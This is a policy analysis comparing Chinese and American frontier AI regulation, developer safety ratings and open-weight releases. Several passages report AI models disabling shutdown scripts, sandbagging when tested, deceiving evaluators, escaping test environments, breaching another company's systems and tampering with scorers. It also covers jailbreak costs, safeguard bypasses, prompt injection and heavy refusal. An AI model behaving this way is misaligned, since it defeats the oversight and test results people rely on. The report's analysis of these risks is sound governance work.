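5. After the launch, the company must stop illegal content when it finds any, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can demand details of the training data and algorithms, and can order the company to suspend the service.

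The Chinese term for this procedure means "filing", but in practice it works like a licence.

The national standard is formally voluntary, though a company that ignored it would struggle to register. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and violence, and nine concern discrimination. The rest concern commercial misconduct, personal rights and reliability. The standard does not list biological weapons, hacking or loss of control as separate risks.

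The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also test the model on at least 300 questions from a separate bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those.

These pass marks are better suited to censorship than to preventing a biological attack. A chatbot that gives a forbidden political answer one time in twenty is a nuisance that officials can correct later, but a single good answer about a pathogen might be enough for an attacker. If a model answers a forbidden question 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

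The test also measures only the model's answers with its safeguards on. The Hangzhou model would pass if it refused crude questions about terrorism, even if it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The Chinese standard has no equivalent of the UK AISI's tests with safeguards off.

If an AI company discovered a danger, Chinese officials would mostly have to rely on the company to tell them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing. According to the summary, Chinese frontier regulation does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on their reporting to the government in time.

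The Interim Measures also exempt a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that only the company's own staff and agents use. If agents in a Hangzhou laboratory broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, China's general laws against hacking would apply, but the developer would not have needed anyone's approval to run the agents.

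### Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on September 14, 2026, is the fullest official Chinese treatment of catastrophic risk. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the CAC's guidance.

TC260 has discussed loss of control since the first version in 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out in that version that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", and warned that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*,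 found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

Version 3.0 treats part of this danger as present rather than future. TC260 now lists "behaviour deviating from expectations" among the ordinary defects of models. A model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating it or hide what it can do. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face breach.

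In the preface, TC260 also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It says this trend has already appeared and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human control. Few allied governments have said as much in an official document.

The biggest addition in version 3.0 is its coverage of agents. They get their own category, which covers stolen identities, excessive permissions, hijacked goals and corrupted memory, and an appendix sets out a framework for managing their risks. A new section on cyberattacks includes agents that start an attack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. AISI recorded this behaviour in its July test of Mythos 5.

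TC260 still grades risks by the three measures it used in version 2.0: where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Because two of these measures describe use, a very capable model that runs only inside its developer's laboratory could get a milder grade than its abilities deserve. The EU and California start from training compute instead, which is a crude measure but applies before anyone uses the model.

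None of this is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), describes the framework as guidance that regulators can measure companies against. That could give it some force, since a company that needs the CAC's approval has a reason to follow documents written under the CAC's guidance. However, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and on catastrophic risk it proposes only to "actively study" shared norms. It also lists foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, in the same chapter that covers models deceiving their evaluators.

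### Who tests Chinese models

China has no single counterpart to CAISI or the UK AISI. Three bodies do parts of the job.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the most regular tests. Companies register their models, and CAICT evaluates them and issues certificates. The latest round was due in June and July 2026. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) for coding safety. It rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". According to ChinAI, CAICT has reported most of its results without naming the models.

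Eleven of the 15 models got a medium or high rating, so CAICT doesn't just give Chinese companies favorable ratings. But registration is voluntary, and because the results are anonymous, customers and foreign governments often can't tell which model to worry about. Some of CAICT's testing also covers content. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk.

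The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closer to testing for catastrophic risks. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used the UK AISI's evaluation software, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated that work in February with tests of cyber offence, deception and self-replication, among other dangers.

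The laboratory also trains its own frontier models, so it would be judging competitors. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand unreleased models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers, or that its findings automatically affect the CAC's decisions.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, sounds most like a national safety institute but was the least able to run tests. It is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget, and AI Frontiers described it mainly as China's voice in international discussions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international organisation based in Shanghai would replace it in that role. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major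 Western democracy, founded that organisation in July 2026.

No Chinese body is publicly known to have both the right to obtain an unreleased frontier model and the job of testing it for dangerous capabilities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews chatbots before launch, but it checks their content rather than their dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory knows how to test for self-replication, but it can test a model before release only if the developer cooperates. Beijing could close this gap without creating a new institution if the CAC refused to register a frontier model until the laboratory had examined it.

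Developers may already share unreleased models with the laboratory privately, but the public has often learned about the dangers of Chinese models from abroad. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released in July, bypassed a test environment at the UK AISI in August.

### Warnings, draft laws and talks with Washington

Chinese officials became more outspoken about catastrophic risk during 2026. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, leak its user's data. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide to using OpenClaw safely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on September 10 that the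 AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

Warnings like these show developers what officials care about, and Chinese companies watch closely for such signals. But the warnings do not require developers to test a model's knowledge of biology.

China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, and Concordia AI covered new drafts by experts in October. Scholars' drafts have no legal standing, though they can influence what the government proposes. An earlier draft, from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would have required a permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list". If the list included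 models above a certain capability, the licensing system would be stricter than any in force in the United States or Europe.

China's talks with the United States have so far produced more plans than action. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The current talks grew out of the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes their aim as a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September the two governments added AI to their trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

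During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to hold another round of talks in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The channel could matter a great deal if an escaped model were spreading across borders. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, the talks had not yet taken place and neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

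Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about loss of control to get little support from Chinese regulators in such talks. They think joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. Their model is the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed as adversaries because neither wanted an accidental war.

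### Does the power to halt a company make China safer?

One argument that China governs AI more safely rests on the strength of its state. If Beijing decides that a model is dangerous, no company can sue to keep it online or spend two years lobbying the legislature. In 2020, the government stopped the financial company Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2021 it ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi. In June 2025, several leading chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during the national university entrance exam. Their developers cited fairness, and it isn't public whether officials ordered the change, but it was probably not a coincidence that competitors disabled a popular feature in the same week.

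The Communist Party also has selfish reasons to keep AI under control, since it tolerates no rival at home and is unlikely to welcome an AI that could become one. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six main risks from AI in September, including a threat to the security of the regime. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, sees reasons for both governments to adopt stronger measures.

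China has stronger formal power to stop a release than Britain does, and its rules are clearer than the export law that the US Commerce Department stretched to cover Fable 5. But however obedient the companies are, that power is useful only if officials learn of the danger and want to act on it. China's rules are weak at bringing dangers to officials' attention, because they don't require anyone to look for dangerous capabilities before a launch.

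The early weeks of Covid-19 are a useful precedent. On January 23, 2020, the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, with a few hours' notice, which few other states could have done. Three weeks earlier, the Wuhan police had reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. The state acted very effectively once its leaders had decided to, but it responded badly to early warnings that embarrassed local officials. A safety researcher at a national champion might face similar pressure.

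Local officials also have reason not to delay a model. Graylin and colleagues report that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. An official who delayed a successful local laboratory's model would do worse on jobs, growth and innovation, and would do better on stability only if Beijing could see that the delay had prevented a disaster. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which gives the government more control over the company and more to lose if it fails.

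Beijing has not used its power over companies to slow frontier development, and Rao reports that it rejected American calls to do so. The refusal may be sensible if Chinese leaders doubt that the United States would slow down too, but it means that their ability to stop a company is not yet evidence of caution.

### Is the system only about censorship?

The opposite argument is that China's regulators protect the party from embarrassing answers and leave catastrophic misuse aside. The registration tests are good evidence for this, and so are the accounts that people close to the regulators gave Graylin and colleagues. They found that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with little attention to weapons. Laboratories treated safety as compliance and largely left loss of control out of their priorities. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues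 that the party's political goals constrain companies and scientists, and calls key parts of the state's approach unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a government white paper on arms control warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals, but not about other AI-related weapons or cyber risks. It also reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

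But China's concerns about AI extend beyond censorship. Xi, the security ministry, the CAC and TC260 have all now raised dangers unrelated to political speech, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for several of them. Triolo thinks the July conference marked the start of a change, while his co-writer Graylin is more doubtful about regulators and laboratories. Both may be right, since researchers and national leaders can change their minds well before the people who process applications do.

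Chinese developers could also use their censorship tools to block dangerous requests. They already build filters, keep banks of forbidden questions and submit their chatbots to officials for review, so adding questions about pathogens and malware would take little extra work. This would make ordinary misuse harder, but it would not change a model's underlying abilities or affect copies with the safeguards removed.

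Some Chinese developers blame the export controls for their neglect of safety, telling Graylin that laboratories short of compute are more likely to cut corners on testing. This is a serious argument that denying chips could make the excluded bloc more careless. But these companies want the controls lifted, and testing a model usually takes far less compute than training it. A laboratory with enough chips to train a frontier model can probably find enough to test whether it helps people make weapons. Fear of losing time to a competitor is a more likely reason for skipping the tests, and American companies have that fear too.

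Chinese law therefore does less about catastrophic risk than the EU's AI Act, and it doesn't require the disclosures that California's SB 53 does. But several allied governments, including the US federal government, Britain, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, also don't require developers to test for catastrophic capabilities. CAISI and the UK AISI do test leading models before release with the developers' consent, and no comparable Chinese practice is publicly known.

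### What stays hidden

China may do more about catastrophic risk than it publishes. The CAC publishes a list of the services it has registered, but not the companies' files, the test results or the applications it has refused. Officials could be asking the strongest developers about biological weapons in private, and they wouldn't need a published rule to make them comply, because the regulator can withhold a licence. The Ministry of State Security could also be running classified tests.

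The same secrecy could hide neglect. If a provincial office approved a model after its developer had found that it could help make a pathogen, outsiders probably wouldn't hear of it. China has no free press to investigate, and an engineer who leaked the result could face prosecution under broad state secrets laws. The White House also won't publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, but American journalists learned much of its contents within weeks, and members of Congress could publicly demand the Commerce Department's reasons for suspending Fable 5.

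## Ratings of developers and their record on safety pledges

A developer may take more care than its government requires, so comparing laws cannot settle which side's companies are safer. Several organisations rate the companies directly. American developers score higher than Chinese ones on average, but the gap depends on whether the raters read documents or test models.

### Nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards, each in the domains closest to their own field. The institute averaged their grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

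| Company | Home country | Score | Grade | Answered the institute's survey | Has a public safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in the UK | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
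| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points, or about one letter grade. But the highest and lowest American scores are 2.01 points apart, almost twice that gap, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba.

Nationality is still a fair guide to the ranking. If each American company is paired with each Chinese one, the American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs, and both exceptions involve xAI. If Mistral is counted as an allied company, the allied company scores higher in 13 of 18 pairs. Most of the American lead comes from the top three companies, though. Meta and xAI together average just under 1, about a quarter of a point above the Chinese average.

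With so few companies, chance could produce a gap like this. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight American and Chinese companies, and 3 of those trios have an average as low as the real Chinese one. If the country labels were assigned at random, China would be this far behind about 5% of the time. Adding Mistral raises the figure to 10 trios out of 84, or 12%.

The institute picked the nine companies mainly for the strength of their models, not at random, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Mistral is the only European company, and the Chinese group leaves out Moonshot AI and ByteDance. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the companies' countries, though they are reasonable evidence about the nine companies.

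Every company that scores above 1 in the Future of Life Institute's ratings is American. The institute overlooks this when it concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one" because the US, China and Europe each have one company with a failing grade.

The average score of the Chinese companies Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and DeepSeek rose slightly, from 0.50 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to 0.68 a year later. The average for the same five American companies barely changed, from 1.76 to 1.78, because xAI's fall from 1.23 to 0.65 offset most of the gains at the other four. The institute has added indicators since 2025, so small changes in score mean little.

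### Where the American lead comes from

The national averages below vary widely by domain. They come from the letter grades, so they are slightly rounded.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
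| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap almost disappears in the current harms domain, which depends most on how models behave. For this domain, reviewers looked at safety benchmarks and each company's record of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. In the other five domains, reviewers relied mostly on what companies publish about themselves.

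Reviewers failed xAI on current harms largely over reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, and they marked Meta down over children's safety. Those harms are grave, but they have little to do with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. In the three domains closest to catastrophe (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety), xAI matches or beats every Chinese company, and Mistral fails all three. The index therefore shows a clearer American lead over Chinese companies on catastrophic risk than the overall scores suggest, and no evidence that European companies are safer than Chinese ones in this area.

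No company did well by absolute standards, and the highest grade for existential safety was a D+. No company had run a trial measuring how much its assessed flagship model increases people's ability to cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

### What the raters could not see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just publishes little. It also has to take official claims as true, and it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it.

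The survey makes this problem worse. The five companies that answered it have an average score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't. That gap of 1.25 is larger than the gap between the American and Chinese companies, and every company that answered outscored every company that didn't. Careful companies may have more to report and more reason to reply. But answering also gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack, so some companies may have scored low because they didn't answer rather than because they neglected safety.

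A lack of public information can also help a company's rating. The institute found no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. Meta lost marks for enforcing an agreement that stops a former director from criticising it. The public knows about this through legal proceedings and press coverage, but a similar dispute at DeepSeek might never be reported.

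Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain and one, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies differently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI, which may explain why all the grades are low but not why some companies did worse than others. National loyalty is also an unlikely explanation, since the panel failed xAI, an American company. A bias towards American laboratories' habit of publishing long safety policies in English is more likely.

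Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. All three Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, so it is hard to separate the effects of nationality and release practice on the index's scores.

The institute tried to be fair to the Chinese companies by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain. It concluded that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect this regulation, not independent leadership on safety. Counting domestic law inflates their scores as ratings of companies, but it ought to count when deciding which states should host frontier AI, because a state deserves credit for making its companies careful.

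The ratings may also miss some of what developers in allied states report to governments. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but California law requires it to report some of them. Mistral's score may miss anything it reports privately to the EU's AI Office.

### What tests of models show

Results from a Chinese rater help test whether the panel's location explains its ranking. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from 15 developers in several countries. Its risk index is based on each model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards. In the platform's first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. They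 were also the only model families to score consistently above 80 out of 100 on a test using 31 jailbreak methods.

Behind those two, Concordia's results did not divide neatly by country. Risk from DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell in three of the four areas, while xAI's Grok became sharply riskier on loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan on biology. Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. After launching a second version of the platform in July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

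American models also differ greatly from one another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four American models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It estimated that an attacker could jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, and Grok for $24 in its weakest area.

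The newest results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American security company launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task, such as by tampering with the program that scores its work. Such cheating is relevant to loss of control because it shows whether a model will break rules to reach a goal. Gray Swan ran each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios.

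| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures come from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names Z.ai, Moonshot AI and the American company Nvidia among the developers of the open-weight models. The Chinese models therefore cheated much more than the best American models but less than the two worst, which were also American.

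The ratings disagree most about Google. The Future of Life Institute places Google DeepMind third, close behind OpenAI, but FAR.AI broke one of Google's models cheaply, and another cheated more than any other model Gray Swan tested. Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points on cheating, so the developer can be a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. According to Faisal, however, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

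Tests of models also have weaknesses. Gray Swan's margins of error are wide: the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests but sells private ones to developers. The bigger problem is that models are getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models. The UK AISI ran into this problem with GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate in the table, which may reflect very good behaviour or an unusual ability to spot tests.

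Even so, raters in Beijing and the United States, using different methods, all put OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top. That is good evidence that these two companies take more care with their models, but much weaker evidence about American companies in general. It gives no reason to prefer xAI to Z.ai.

US chip policy does not reflect these differences. The list of companies that may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence includes xAI but not Anthropic.

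### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 that have published one. The number of companies with published frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

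| Home country | Companies that signed | Companies that published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| US | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| UAE | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 17 allied companies kept this promise, and none of the three Chinese companies did. Z.ai and Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they haven't broken the promise, but outsiders also have no pledge to hold them to.

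The published frameworks scored low, however, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed them in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so higher standards are possible.

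Most of the frameworks give managers wide discretion. Companies write that they "may consider" pausing development, or will act "as appropriate", without saying who decides. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not whether they followed it, and a young industry was bound to score badly against the standards of nuclear power. Their study, from the non-profit SaferAI, also doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks.

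### Retreat from pledges to pause

Some early frameworks made the stronger promise that the company would stop if a model crossed a danger threshold before adequate safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without similar precautions.

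Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems even when this is "demonstrably unsafe". The companies could answer that if a careful developer stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. That may be true, but this reasoning makes each company's precautions depend on its least careful close competitor.

These conditional pledges matter for the argument that denying chips to China gives American developers time to be careful. Suppose three American laboratories each promise to pause at a danger threshold unless a competitor less than six months behind continues development. If export controls put China two years behind while the three stay within six months of one another, none of them has to pause. A lead over China would make the pledges binding only if the American companies also stopped racing each other.

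Chinese companies had no comparable pledges to weaken, so they have not retreated in this way. A weakened American framework still commits a company to more than no framework. But the retreat suggests that voluntary commitments last only while they are easy to keep. California's SB 53 does little to prevent such retreats, because a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI supported being able to slow or halt work on frontier models, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also said he would back a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these proposals would require companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause or who would judge it. Such a plan would need Beijing's cooperation, which export controls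 may make harder to get.

Governments have not produced a firmer pledge. On November 9, 2026, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or agreed limit on risk. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, so both allied governments and American companies were split over the pledge.

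### A closer look at the top-rated company

Raters who work from public documents can be too generous as well as too harsh. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

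METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If Anthropic, the highest-rated developer in the world, is safe chiefly because its models are not yet capable enough to be dangerous, its record so far is weak evidence of how it would handle more capable ones.

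Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical outsider see material it had kept from the public. No comparable review of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai appears to be public. Their unpublished practices could be better than their scores suggest. They could also be worse than the public evidence suggests, as METR found with Anthropic's monitoring.

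## Open-weight releases by US and Chinese developers

The clearest difference between the leading American and Chinese developers is whether they release the weights of their best models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three developers with the highest safety ratings, sell access to theirs but don't release the weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and usually Alibaba let anyone download them. This matters for catastrophic risk because a developer can't recall weights once other people have copied them.

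### What a developer gives up

Anthropic could suspend and repair Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because it controlled every copy, but Z.ai could not do the same for a copy of its GLM-5.2 model on someone else's server. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers also can't watch for misuse or ban users after publishing a model's weights. Users can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

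Refusal tests are less informative for open models than for closed ones, because attackers can remove an open model's refusals, while most attackers using a closed model have to find a way around them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards.

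### Four releases

| Model | Weights published | Known steps before publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | OpenAI tested a copy it had trained for biological and cyber misuse, and outside experts reviewed the method |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | Z.ai reported no test results on cyberattacks or safeguards |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | The model was online for 11 days, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test on July 23 |
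| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | August 28, 2026 | Z.ai published cyber scores and gave selected security partners about two weeks with the model |

OpenAI ran the most suitable test of the four. It made a copy of gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the "high" capability level in its safety framework. gpt-oss was also well behind OpenAI's best model. No law required OpenAI to run the test before publishing gpt-oss.

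The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It also reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

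CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved working step by step towards an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), so it would rarely refuse an attacker who doesn't state a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct, so the results don't show how much the model would help someone make a pathogen.

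Moonshot AI had an official warning about Kimi K3 before it published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. Moonshot uploaded the weights four days later, one day ahead of its own schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The company may have judged the model too weak to be very dangerous, and the assessment gave some grounds for that view. But an outside test is of limited use if the developer does not have to respond to it.

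Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws than the company had expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. The plan resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though Z.ai's partners had about two weeks before everyone else got the weights. That was enough time to fix some flaws, but users can remove any safeguards Z.ai added in those weeks.

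GLM-5.3's licence adds little protection, partly because criminals would ignore any licence. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review only if a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue wants to sell access to the model.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but its finding is in line with what CAISI and SaferAI found in the previous version.

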